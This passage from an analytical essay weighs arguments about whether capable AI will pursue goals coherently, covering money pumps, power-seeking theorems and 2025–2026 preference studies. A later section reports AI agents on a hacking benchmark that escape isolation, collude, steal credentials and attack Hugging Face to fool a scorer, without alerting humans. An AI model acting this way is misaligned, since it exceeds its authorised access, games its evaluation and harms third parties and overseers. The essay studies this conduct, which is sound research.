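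People also choose which arguments to write down. For the analysts with separate figures, a convincing argument has a likelihood ratio of 3. An attempt that produces no convincing argument has a ratio of 1/3, because this happens a quarter of the time if the company is sound and three quarters of the time if it isn't. If an analyst looks in five places and finds five convincing arguments, the combined ratio is 243. If she looks in eight places and finds five, it is 9, and if she looks in ten and finds five, it is 1, which means the search gives no evidence either way. Her written list is the same in all three cases. Few writers report the arguments they tried and dropped, so a reader may have to guess how many there were, and a writer who was looking for support will probably have looked in more places.

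Uncertainty about the dependence itself makes more difference than one might expect. Compare five arguments with separate premises, which have a ratio of 243, with five that share a premise and Claveau's kind of bias, which have a ratio of 3. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that they share one. It would be natural to average the two ratios and get 219, but the correct method is to average the probabilities of seeing five convincing arguments, separately for a true and a false conclusion:

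(0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.75⁵) / (0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.25⁵) = 11.

A one-in-ten chance of a shared premise cuts the ratio from 243 to 11, so the probability of the conclusion rises from 20 to 74 per cent instead of to 98. If the chance of a shared premise is one in two, the ratio is 3.9 and the probability reaches only 50 per cent. The effect is this large because five arguments for a false conclusion are very unlikely to all be convincing if their premises are separate, but it would be unsurprising if they shared a false premise. Even an unlikely shared premise therefore accounts for most of the probability that the list is convincing and wrong.

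## Testing the premise that capable AI will pursue goals coherently

A shared premise strongly affects what a list of arguments is worth, so it needs checking. The most widely shared premise in the AI debate is that capable AI will pursue goals coherently. Its defenders have often relied on theory alone, arguing that inconsistent behaviour is wasteful, that a very intelligent system would get rid of the waste, and that it would therefore end up acting like an expected-utility maximiser.

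### The money pump and the theorem

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a penny to swap something for a thing it prefers. It starts with A, and a trader makes three offers:

1. The trader offers C in exchange for A and a penny. The agent prefers C to A, so it accepts.
2. The trader offers B in exchange for C and a penny, and the agent accepts.
3. The trader offers A in exchange for B and a penny, and the agent accepts.

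The agent has A again and is three cents poorer. After a thousand rounds, it has lost 30 dollars. An agent that ranked A over B, B over C, and therefore A over C would have refused the first offer.

The money pump works only on an agent that considers each offer separately. An agent that foresaw the whole series could refuse to start, or notice the cycle and drop one of its preferences. People who expect AI to become coherent welcome the last possibility, because it is a way for a clever agent to make its preferences consistent.

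John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem in the 1940s about agents that are already consistent. It concerns preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. They assumed four things:

- **Completeness.** Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** If it prefers L to M and M to N, it prefers L to N.
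- **Continuity.** If it prefers L to M and M to N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
- **Independence.** If it prefers L to M, it also prefers a mixture of L and N to the same mixture of M and N.

For any agent that meets these conditions, there is a utility function u, which gives each outcome a number, such that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has the higher total of

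p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …,

where p₁ is the probability of outcome x₁, and so on.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, regards the theorem as a way of describing choices compactly. Ten outcomes give 45 pairs to choose between, but if the choices are transitive, a ranking of the ten describes them all. Ten numbers are also enough to describe the choices between the infinitely many lotteries over those outcomes. The theorem places no limits on the numbers, so an agent could give its highest number to any outcome, whether world peace or a world in which every teapot faces north.

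The money pump and similar arguments are supposed to explain why a clever agent would satisfy the conditions. Shah set out how people got from there to a prediction about AI:

1. An agent that violates the conditions follows a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy never does worse and sometimes does better.
2. If people could notice such a failure in a superintelligent agent, so could the agent, and it would fix the failure if that was worth the trouble.
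3. So a superintelligent agent will look to people like an expected-utility maximiser.
4. Expected-utility maximisers are dangerous if their utility function is even slightly wrong.

### Any behaviour maximises something

In 2018, Shah argued that step 3 is true but rules out no behaviour, so step 4 can't follow from it. For example, we can define a utility function for a robot that twitches at random, awarding one point for every moment in which the robot does what it would have done anyway, given its history, and zero otherwise. The robot always earns the maximum score, so it is a perfect expected-utility maximiser, even though it has no plans and no use for resources.

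Someone who had used the same construction in an earlier paper pointed out a gap in it. Suppose the robot's normal behaviour will break it after five moves, earning it five points. If it departed from its routine once and survived, it might collect hundreds. The scoring therefore needs an extra rule that the robot scores nothing from its first departure onward. A robot that departs on the fifth move then gets only four points, so the routine is optimal even though it breaks the robot.

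The same reasoning defeats the money pump argument. If the agent cares about whole histories, then "A, at the start" and "A, after three trades" are different outcomes, and an agent that trades in a circle may prefer to do so. To show that it is inconsistent, we have to go beyond the theorem and assume that it cares about the state it ends up in, such as which item it holds and how many pennies it has left.

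Shah also argues for this conclusion by considering an AI that could predict everything perfectly. Its choices would involve no uncertainty, so little besides transitivity would still apply among the four conditions. If AI is dangerous in our world, it should also be dangerous with perfect prediction, but nobody thinks that danger follows from transitivity.

Shah did not conclude that AI is safe. He thought people might well build goal-directed systems, and that an agent with an explicitly written utility function would usually be goal-directed, since a function that somebody can write down has to be fairly simple. He argued that the case for danger has to come from facts about people and training. He later said he had come to think it more likely that powerful AI would come from reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it. This made him expect goal-directed systems more,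 although he didn't think the connection was clear.

One reviewer thought that Shah had refuted something Yudkowsky never claimed. The reviewer read Yudkowsky as claiming that *if* an agent is goal-directed, then expected-utility maximisation is the right mathematical model of it, and agreed that this claim has little content without further constraints. Shah answered that, whatever Yudkowsky meant, readers came away believing that the theorems imply goal-directed AI.

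A more recent critic of Shah's argument said that if developers grade an AI on what it achieves, strategies that go in circles will score badly, and training will remove any preference for them, as evolution does in animals. Another commenter replied that this is a good argument of the kind Shah had asked for. The case for danger rests on two claims, that AI will care about outcomes and that a highly competent agent that cares about outcomes will seek resources and resist interference. The coherence arguments support only the second claim. The first needs separate support, which training on outcomes might provide.

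That commenter expects powerful AI to care almost exclusively about outcomes, but says that no proof rules out the alternatives and that this possibility matters for alignment. It's also unclear which outcomes the training argument covers. A program rewarded for writing code that passes tests has been pushed to care about passing tests, or to behave as if it did. The argument needs another step to show that the program would care how the world looks next year.

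### Preferences with gaps

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has challenged the coherence arguments in another way, by questioning completeness. Suppose somebody can't rank a job in Oslo against a job in Lisbon, and still can't when the Lisbon employer offers an extra 100 dollars a year. They have a gap in their preferences. If they were indifferent between the original jobs, they would prefer the Lisbon job with the extra money.

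No utility function fits this person, because Oslo would need the same number as both Lisbon jobs, and those two need different numbers. The person is also open to a kind of money pump. Starting with the better-paid Lisbon job, they might swap it for Oslo, since they have no preference against doing so, and then swap Oslo for the ordinary Lisbon job, ending up with 100 dollars a year less and nothing in return.

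An agent that remembers its past choices can avoid this kind of loss by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already given up. For example, someone who has given up a better-paid job in Lisbon would turn down a lower-paid one there. The agent doesn't need a utility function to follow this rule.

If the coffee robot from earlier had a gap of this kind between being switched off now and being switched off next week, it would have no reason to give anything up for the delay. Such a robot is mathematically possible, but the mathematics doesn't show how to train one.

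### How strong the pull towards coherence is

Katja Grace, who works on AI Impacts, concedes Shah's main point in her reply to him. She agrees that a twitching robot has no reason to become coherent, but argues that a system that already cares a little about outcomes does. Its inconsistencies get in the way of what it cares about, so it will be inclined to remove them if it can modify itself.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, then asked how far that pull would take a system. She argues that "goal-directed" can mean several things, and that the kind of goal-directedness favoured by economic pressure or training may not be the kind that makes AI deadly. A utility maximiser is dangerous with a great many goals, because controlling more of the world nearly always helps it achieve them. If one person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be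 a cube, they could agree on red cubes, but they would still fight over the energy needed to make them.

A system can tend to bring about some result in many circumstances without taking every effective opportunity to do so. Grace calls such systems pseudo-agents, and points out that every physical system is one, since true maximisation takes more computation than anything could perform. She imagines a series of thermostats. The first is an ordinary thermostat, a later one works the windows cleverly, and the last buys research, influences the local culture and builds a mining empire to keep the room at 68 degrees. A house-cleaning robot made of an enormous number of if-then reflexes might be useful without tending to move further along the series, because none of its reflexes leads it to think about improving itself.

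She adds that buyers may not want the most coherent AI. If maximisers do damage whenever their goal is slightly wrong, customers will notice the smaller damage first, and the most profitable level of coherence could be well short of the maximum. Similarly, employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who advance the company in unforeseen ways.

Even a system that tries to make its preferences coherent may fail. In Grace's example, an agent prefers apples to bananas, ranks bananas equal to oranges, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it decides they are equal. But it still prefers pears to apples and apples to bananas, while ranking bananas equal to oranges and oranges equal to pears, so a trader could still take its money through repeated trades. Grace guesses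 that such repairs fail less often than they succeed, but doesn't know.

Her argument depends on where on the series the danger starts, and she says she doesn't know that either. She says that people are probably not very far along it, yet are enough like maximisers to be alarming. That makes it hard to accept that only strict maximisation makes goals deadly. She does establish that the pull towards coherence has a finite strength and that the danger requires some minimum amount of coherence, but nobody has measured that strength or that minimum.

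### What the power-seeking theorems leave out

Other researchers tried to prove more directly that AI would seek power. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, examines those proofs and separates three claims:

- Some things, such as money or power, would help an agent to achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would pursue those things.
- They would pursue them far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

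Thorstad distinguishes Goal Realization, Goal Pursuit and Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, and the argument for disaster needs the last. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. He also notes that many arguments for Goal Pursuit assume that AI is well modelled as optimising something, often expected utility, and cites the philosopher Adam Bales for the view that this may not be obvious.

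The best-known theorem, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, compares an agent's options under different ways of assigning rewards to outcomes. For example, suppose an AI can either be off or stay on and choose among three other final states, and it cares only about which of the four it ends up in. Across all the ways of assigning four different rewards to these states, "off" gets the highest reward in a quarter of cases, so the best choice involves staying on in the other three quarters.

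Developers don't choose rewards at random, and Thorstad objects that the theorem describes what would happen if nobody applied judgement to the design. He adds that keeping options open and avoiding shutdown fall well short of taking over the world. Turner has acknowledged that the rewards people actually provide may not resemble a random draw, but thinks the result is still very informative about the pressures that optimisation creates.

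An older model, which Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares published in 2015, divides the universe into regions filled with bits. The agent can use up a good bit in any region to gain a unit of energy, then spend that energy restoring a used bit in another. It wants as many good bits as possible but values them differently by region. If bits where people live have a weight of 1 and bits in another region have a weight of 3, the agent gains by using up ours to restore the others. Thorstad finds this unsurprising, since the agent is using up something it cares less about, as he does when he grinds coffee beans every morning. With the weights reversed, the agent would use up the other region's bits for our benefit, and he expects designers to give our region a high weight.

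Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that a high weight on our region wouldn't protect us, because the agent would still rearrange it to suit its own preferences, which are unlikely to match ours. Thorstad replies that this goes beyond what they prove.

He also suggests simple fixes, such as having the agent multiply the value of each act by the probability that people would judge it not to be catastrophic. An act worth 1,000 with a 1 per cent chance of being acceptable would then count for 10, and an act worth 50 with a 99 per cent chance would count for 49.5. A pessimist would answer that nobody knows how to put such a rule into a trained system and check that it is there. That may be right, but it's the premise about inner goals, which has its own row on the map of Yudkowsky's items, so the theorems alone don't show that disaster will follow.

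### Whether the danger is in the plans

Yudkowsky replies that the objectors should be looking at the plans rather than the agent. A device with no desires could search through possible plans and print the one that would result in the most paperclips. Some plans involve running a factory well. Others involve building more factories, and better ones still involve making sure that nobody can close them. Stopping the programmers would lead to more paperclips, and this would be true even if nobody had built the device. Any search that is good enough will find such plans, whatever is doing the searching.

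If he is right, the dangers on a list can share a premise without that being a flaw in the list. A doctor who predicts a fever, a rash and a sore throat from one infection has one well-supported diagnosis with several consequences. Predicting more symptoms doesn't make the diagnosis more likely, though observing one of them would. Similarly, a well-supported premise can justify a list of thirty dangers, but the length of the list isn't evidence for the premise.

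Turner has observed that developers train an agent, whose plans come from whatever it has learned to consider, rather than picking plans out of the space of all plans. A defender of Yudkowsky answered that the world also affects which agents training produces, because it corrects an agent's false beliefs but not an aim that merely happened to fit the training.

Shah offered Google Maps as an example of planning without danger, since it searches through routes and finds very good ones without trying to gain resources. The reviewer who had disagreed with him replied that Google Maps uses a model of the world that somebody gave it, whereas a generally intelligent system builds its own and will find from it that gaining resources is useful. The reviewer also thought it made little difference whether a person or the AI carried out the plan, because a person following instructions they can't understand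 is only acting for the AI.

In a similar exchange about chess, one commenter noted that nobody had seen superhuman chess and Go programs shut down other programs on the computer to get more memory. Another explained how a program might learn to. A chess program that searches very widely early in the game could use up all the memory, and the operating system might respond by closing other programs. The chess program would then have more memory, search further and win more often, so training would reinforce the early burst of searching even though the chess program never represented the other programs.

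This fits Yudkowsky's picture, because a blind process can find the harmful strategy in the environment. The first commenter concluded instead that whether it happens depends on details, such as whether the trained part of the program controls how the search widens, and that a programmer could prevent it by capping the memory, without knowing any theorem about goals.

Yudkowsky's defence also assumes that the search scores plans only by the number of paperclips they produce. Stopping the programmers scores highest on that measure, but if the score also depends on how the paperclips are produced, a different plan scores highest. So the defence, too, needs the claim that powerful AI will choose plans almost entirely by their outcomes. It does show that a system can be dangerous without anything like human desires.

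### Amodei's charge

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, brought this dispute to a much larger audience with *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of about 20,000 words. It was published on January 26, 2026, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*. In the pessimistic argument Amodei describes, developers train an AI in many environments to achieve many goals. Gaining power helps with nearly all of them, and the AI learns this general lesson and applies it to the real world. He objects that pessimists mistake a vague argument about incentives, one that "masks many hidden assumptions", for proof.

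In "The Adolescence of Technology", Dario Amodei says that one of the most important hidden assumptions in the simple argument for AI power-seeking is that an AI must focus obsessively on a "single, coherent, narrow goal" and pursue it in a clean, consequentialist way. Anthropic's researchers have found models to be psychologically much more complicated. In his account, a model picks up a wide range of humanlike personas from the text it first learns from, and later training mostly selects among these rather than installing a new goal. Later training can also teach a model how to go about a task, so it needn't work out its methods from the goal alone. In a footnote, he mentions other hidden assumptions without discussing them. He thinks they should make people less worried about the simple power-seeking story and more worried about behaviour nobody anticipated.

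Amodei rejects the idea that misalignment is inevitable, or even probable, from first principles, but a more moderate version of the argument does worry him. He argues that AI models develop many strange behaviours, some of which will be coherent and persistent, and some destructive. A model might conclude that it is in a video game whose aim is to defeat everyone else, or absorb the plots of too many stories about rebellious machines. He also says that models' long-term coherence increases as they become capable of longer tasks. His version therefore needs a premise about coherence too, but it needs only some coherent behaviour, some of the time, and doesn't need the goal to be power.

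*On The Adolescence of Technology*, a critical review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, includes Yudkowsky's reply that the number of goals makes no difference. He says people talk about a superintelligence that wants only paperclips because the calculations are easier, and that one that wanted paperclips, staples, giant clocks and a hundred other things would be just as dangerous. A LessWrong commenter explained that if the value of paperclips levels off after the first million but the value of staples never does, nearly everything in the universe ends up as staples.

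That addresses only the part of the objection about a single goal. An agent that adds up a hundred values and maximises the total is still a coherent consequentialist. The kind of value also matters. Paperclips, staples and clocks are all things an agent could want more of, whereas Thorstad's scruples about robbing banks limit what he will do to get more of anything. Adding a scruple like that to the list could change the result. thezvi seems to allow for this, saying that power is useful for any goal it doesn't directly contradict.

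Mowshowitz also denies that the argument needs consequentialism. He thinks an agent devoted to virtue would conclude it was good to become more powerful, and a rule-following agent would do the same within its rules, unless its designers had made it rather dumb. He expects the psychological complexity to disappear as AI improves, because he regards it as a way of coping with limitations. This is a prediction about how AI will develop, so Amodei's experience with current models can't refute it. But Mowshowitz offers little support for it beyond saying that the same thing happens to people who become sufficiently advanced in a narrow field.

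### Consequentialist reasoning or trained habits

In the LessWrong discussion of what Amodei might have meant, one commenter argued that instrumental convergence already explains a great deal in economics, biology, computer security and competitive games. The commenter said the mild behaviour of today's AI doesn't count against it, because today's AI isn't very powerful. The commenter also argued that a system that shows no sign of seeking power won't be powerful enough for what its makers want, and that if somebody built a safe one, someone else could build a stronger one without the restraint.

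Another commenter answered with two imaginary programming assistants. One searches for the actions that would maximise the probability that the software gets written, and finds that taking over the world is among them. The other was trained to do the sorts of things that produce good code. It can follow the argument for taking over the world, but it then goes back to writing code, as a person might after hearing a clever case for doing something mad. The commenter suspected that the dispute depends on which of the two future AI will resemble, and thought that present language models look more like the second.

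People reason backwards from goals, but they also act on what they recognize from experience. Nobody could have landed on the Moon without the first kind of thinking. But according to one commenter, research on expertise finds that experts in most established fields see the right move at once, and that working everything out from consequences is slow, error-prone and typical of novices. Another commenter thought this was weak evidence, since people fail for many reasons, and that the power of consequentialism is easier to see in fierce competition with few rules and no limit on how much the winners can gain.

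The first commenter also denied that the dispute depends on which type of AI people build, because consequentialism is powerful regardless. But this reply relies heavily on the prediction that someone else will build a stronger, unrestrained system, which is a claim about competition between developers. If the case for coherence is repaired this way, it belongs in the map's row for the premise that nobody can hold back AGI for long, because it would fail if governments could stop the unrestrained systems. The second commenter didn't think the argument from trained habits was strong enough to risk building AGI on.

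Pessimists also disagree among themselves about this premise. *Foom & Doom 2*, an essay by someone who expects alignment to be hard but is less pessimistic than Yudkowsky, lists "consequentialist preferences" as one of three points on which the two seem to differ, along with the analogy with evolution and how narrow a target alignment has to hit.

### What is left for evidence

Writing out the coffee argument revealed two hidden premises that matter here: that the AI pursues its errand in every situation, and that no restraint it learned in training outweighs the errand. Theory gives good reason to believe that if both are true of a highly capable system, it will usually try to gain resources and stay on. Theory gives much less reason to believe either premise.

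The difference has a large effect on the calculation. Suppose one person reads the theorems as close to a proof and gives the coherence premise a 95 per cent chance of being true. By the formula from the fraud case, a list of arguments that all need this premise can have a likelihood ratio of up to 20, which would raise a 20 per cent probability of the conclusion to 83 per cent. Suppose another person gives a 60 per cent chance to the premise about pursuing the errand everywhere and, if that holds, a 50 per cent chance to the premise about restraints. The chance that both are true is then 30 per cent, so the ratio is at most about 1.4, and the same list would raise 20 per cent to no more than about 26 per cent. These figures are invented, but someone who accepts every theorem in this section could hold either set.

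To choose between them, we would need to know whether systems trained on longer and longer tasks start to carry aims from one task into the next, and whether they drop a learned restraint when it keeps them from succeeding. Researchers can look for both in models that companies already sell, which is easier than finding out what a superintelligence would do, but the answers may change as models improve.

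## What AI systems of 2025 and 2026 show about coherent goal pursuit

Researchers have studied how coherently the language models of 2025 and 2026 pursue goals by asking them to choose between outcomes, offering them incentives and analysing their errors. In the summer of 2026, researchers also had to work out why hundreds of AI agents had attacked a real company.

### Choices that fit one ranking

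Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, showed 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and asked which outcome in each pair they would prefer. The outcomes included "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". The models could answer only A or B. The researchers asked about each pair in both orders and combined the answers, because the order can affect the choice.

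They then looked for a utility function that would reproduce each model's choices. Every outcome x gets an average utility μ and a spread σ, and the chance that the model picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)).

Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, which turns the gap between two outcomes' numbers into the probability that the model chooses the outcome with the higher number. A gap of zero gives 50 per cent and a gap of one gives 84. If a model chose at random, no set of numbers would predict its answers to pairs left out of the fit better than chance.

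The numbers predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. The researchers also looked for cycles in the models' preferences, which a money pump exploits. A model choosing at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of sets of three options, and the largest models did so in under 1 per cent. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the probability-weighted average of its outcomes, as an expected-utility maximiser would. In 20 small scenarios, they tended to value an intermediate state according to the outcomes it made likely. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time.

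Some of the preferences were ones no developer would have chosen. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models gave lower ratings to futures in which their own strongly held preferences had changed, though most of them also gave negative ratings to gaining power by force. Mazeika and colleagues say the ratings don't show that current models actively resist changes to their preferences.

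These results fit the idea that capable systems become more coherent, but the method may make the models look more consistent than they are. If a model picks option A regardless of its content, combining its answers from both orders makes it look indifferent when it is inconsistent. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) cites earlier findings that a model's choices depend on the order and wording of the options, and argues that several rankings describe a model better than one. For example, a model might rank policies by cost when a question mentions money and by safety when it mentions children. A single average ranking could predict most of its answers without being the ranking it used in either case.

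A model's numerical answers are harder to reconcile with one another than its simple choices. If a model estimates that a customer would pay 30 dollars for a lamp and 20 for a clock, it should also estimate that the customer would pay 10 dollars to exchange the clock for the lamp. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested answers of this kind and concluded that no single utility function can faithfully summarise them. The models were estimating somebody else's preferences, so the result may show poor estimation rather than that the models lack consistent preferences. Still, having a ranking without cycles is a much weaker condition than maximising expected utility, which also requires the sizes of the gaps between options to be consistent.

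It is also unclear where the consistency comes from. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' utilities resemble each other more, and suggest that overlapping training text is the reason. If so, the models may have picked up a fairly consistent ranking from human writing, and the 23 models are much weaker evidence than 23 independent confirmations. This would differ from the process in the coherence arguments, in which a capable agent removes its own inconsistencies because they leave it worse off.

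### Whether models work for what they prefer

The coffee argument works only if the AI acts to bring about what it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models do this. They first repeated the choice experiment with seven newer models, on religions, animal species, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94 per cent of the choices held back for checking, so the rankings were highly coherent.

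They then gave the models four kinds of writing task: essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's piece won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. A panel of three language models compared the two pieces without seeing the promised outcomes.

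Across 8,400 pairs, the piece written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the comparisons that did not end in a tie (95 per cent confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6), which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect.

The models could write better when prompted to. Adding a plea for effort produced the better piece 77 per cent of the time, and calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" did so 61 per cent of the time. When the models were told that winning would fund something harmful, their work beat work written with no sponsor in only 40.5 per cent of comparisons. They may have been holding back, which would mean that a value from training affected how well they worked. But the researchers picked harmful causes that developers train models to oppose, instead of using each model's ranking.

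A coherent ranking of outcomes is poor evidence that a model has the corresponding goals. The experiment is less informative about agents, because a model that writes one essay has no other way to bring about the outcome it prefers. Zhou and Ackerman also cite earlier work in which models' preferences did predict what they advised about donations and which requests they refused.

### Wrong goals and random errors

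Another way to test the premise is to ask whether a model's failures look like the pursuit of a wrong goal. Some errors are the same every time and others vary, and statisticians call the two components bias and variance:

error = bias² + variance.

An empty kitchen scale should read zero. If it always reads 3 grams, all of its error is bias. If it reads 1 gram half the time and 5 grams the other half, the average is still 3, so bias² is 9, but the readings also have a variance of 4. The total error is 13, and variance accounts for 31 per cent of it. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, call this share error-incoherence. It would be low for an AI that consistently pursued the wrong goal and high for one that failed differently each time.

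The researchers ran at least 30 attempts at each question or task, covering science, general knowledge, programming and AI safety. The models included Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. Errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Models usually reason for longer on harder questions, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts that ran longer than the median were much more incoherent than the shorter ones, but about as accurate.

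Errors by larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions and tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Making the networks larger reduced bias faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily. The researchers expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a misaligned goal.

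That forecast is based on 2025 models and on a measure of outcomes rather than aims. A burglar who tries the same bank every night and gets in one night in three has inconsistent results but a consistent aim. The researchers showed with one of the models that averaging several answers reduces the variance, though they point out that an agent usually can't undo its actions in the world and try again. They also note that their tasks had clear right answers, and they believe that training had rewarded roughly what people wanted. Where training rewards the wrong thing, they worry that bias would come to dominate as models improve.

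### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The test's makers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets cannot be broken into this way, so many agents had a task they could not complete as instructed.

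OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The fullest account of their motives is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two METR members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts include the agents' written reasoning, and words such as "believed" refer here to what the agents wrote.

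The agents had found a way to work out the flags without using the specified weakness. They believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained that way. OpenAI had set up no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags. Instead they worked for days on ways to fool the scorer, and METR judged that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

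METR had an AI system label the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, allowing several labels for each agent. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 as wanting solutions or records of earlier attempts, 66 as having a broader interest in credentials and shared infrastructure, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. METR didn't have time to check these labels carefully.

The transcripts contradict Fortune's (2026) July report that the AI didn't know it was hacking. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and one noted that the user had authorised only the target server. One agent refused to take part, and another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines, although it kept using stolen credentials. Another thought about emailing a real researcher, asked the other agents for consent, and dropped the idea when one objected. But these concerns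 rarely had much effect. One agent wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none did.

#### Two readings of the agents' behaviour

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called the incident a major warning shot in a post on Planned Obsolescence, but a commenter on a copy of the post suggested that the system was just trying very hard to finish its task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful for that. The labelled motives mostly fit this reading. So does the fact that the agents tried to deceive the automated scorer far more than they tried to deceive people. One of the main organising agents hoped that Hugging Face's systems would be connected to the test, and it seemed to lose interest when others found no connection, though its transcript ends soon afterwards.

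Task persistence doesn't explain why agents gave up their own chances of success. Several volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail, so that others could learn how the scoring worked. One, with most of its budget left, wrote that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero" and that the sacrifice was rational. Others shared discoveries that were of no use for their own task, or passed their notes to a successor when their time was running out. There were exceptions, such as an agent that removed its experiment after deciding the risk to its own task was too high.

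The other reading is that the agents showed instrumental behaviour without a lasting goal. They collected credentials, internet access, tools and allies, which help with almost any purpose, often with only a vague hope of finding something useful. This is roughly what instrumental convergence predicts. But METR describes no agent with a long-term aim of its own beyond the test and the group. Many agents arrived with one task and quickly took on work that others gave them. An agent that drops its task when its peers ask isn't pursuing that task in every situation.

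We would need to see what such agents do with their access after passing the test to tell the readings apart. The incident provides little evidence of that, because many of the agents stopped suddenly on July 12 for unknown reasons. METR's investigation also did not cover how training had produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

Either way, the incident supports the coffee argument's premise that a learned restraint may not outweigh the errand. It gives less support to the premise that an AI pursues its errand everywhere, because OpenAI describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks.

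The number of agents makes the evidence look stronger than it is. About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model, which OpenAI calls "highly-persistent", and they read the same messages. Seven hundred copies that influence each other are much closer to one observation than to 700. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly released OpenAI model. METR also used GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts and found that it often adopted the agents' point of view uncritically.

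### Updating all the arguments at once

Evidence about a shared premise should change that premise's probability once, which then changes the strength of every argument that needs it. For the person who gave the premise about pursuing the errand everywhere a 60 per cent chance and the premise about restraints a 50 per cent chance, a list that needs both could raise the probability of the conclusion from 20 per cent to at most 26 per cent.

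Suppose this person thinks the Hugging Face incident was three times as likely if restraints give way as if they hold. The odds on the restraint premise go from 1 to 1 to 3 to 1, which is 75 per cent. The chance that both premises hold is now

0.6 × 0.75 = 45 per cent.

By the formula from the fraud case, the likelihood ratio of the whole list is at most 1/(1 − 0.45), or about 1.8, however many arguments the list contains. The list can therefore raise a probability of 20 per cent to at most 31 per cent.

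The calculation also has to include the evidence about the other premise, that an AI pursues its errand everywhere. If the writing experiment and the ease with which agents took on each other's work are together twice as likely when that premise is false, its probability falls from 60 to 43 per cent. The chance that both premises hold is then 32 per cent, and the list can raise a starting probability of 20 per cent to about 27 per cent, almost the same as before any of this evidence was included. The likelihood ratios are invented, and the calculation treats the two premises as independent. They may not be, since training that makes an agent more persistent might also weaken its restraints.

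The same update weakens optimistic arguments that depend on learned restraints, because it lowers the chance that the restraints will hold from 50 to 25 per cent.

Sometimes the evidence supports an item on a list without supporting the premise behind it. Yudkowsky argues in item 35 that AIs set to police one another will cooperate instead, and he imagines a bargain between systems with lasting aims. The agents in July cooperated on a large scale, but METR found that explicit trades were a very small minority of their messages, and most agents shared what they had. If AIs tend to help each other without bargaining, an argument like item 35 could hold even if the coherence premise is false, but it would have to be rewritten with a premise about loyalty between copies. METR had to consider the possibility of such help in its own work, and said it couldn't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had misled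 the investigators about the agents it was reading.

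## Finding one observation that has been counted several times

Two arguments can have entirely different premises and still rest on the same observation. Suppose a detective finds a muddy footprint in a burgled house. She concludes from the mud that the burglar came through the garden, and from the size of the print that he is tall. Neither conclusion depends on the other, since a short man could also have come through the garden. But if the postman left the footprint, she loses her evidence for both conclusions.

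Discrediting evidence that several arguments share does less damage than refuting a premise they share, because the arguments lose support but their premises may still be true.

In the AI debate, pessimists often appeal to human evolution and optimists to the good behaviour of present chatbots.

### Human evolution in the pessimists' arguments

Natural selection favoured traits that increased our ancestors' inclusive genetic fitness, meaning their success in passing on their genes. It produced people who enjoy sex and good food but hardly ever try to maximise their genetic fitness, and who invented contraception. Pessimists compare natural selection to a training process and people to the resulting AI.

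Yudkowsky relies on this case in four items of his list:

- **Item 16:** Training hard on a goal doesn't produce a mind that pursues the goal. He says this is what happened in the only case we know about.
- **Item 15:** People's behaviour parted from reproduction late and quickly, in a burst of new technology. He expects fast gains in an AI's ability to break many of its safeguards at about the same time.
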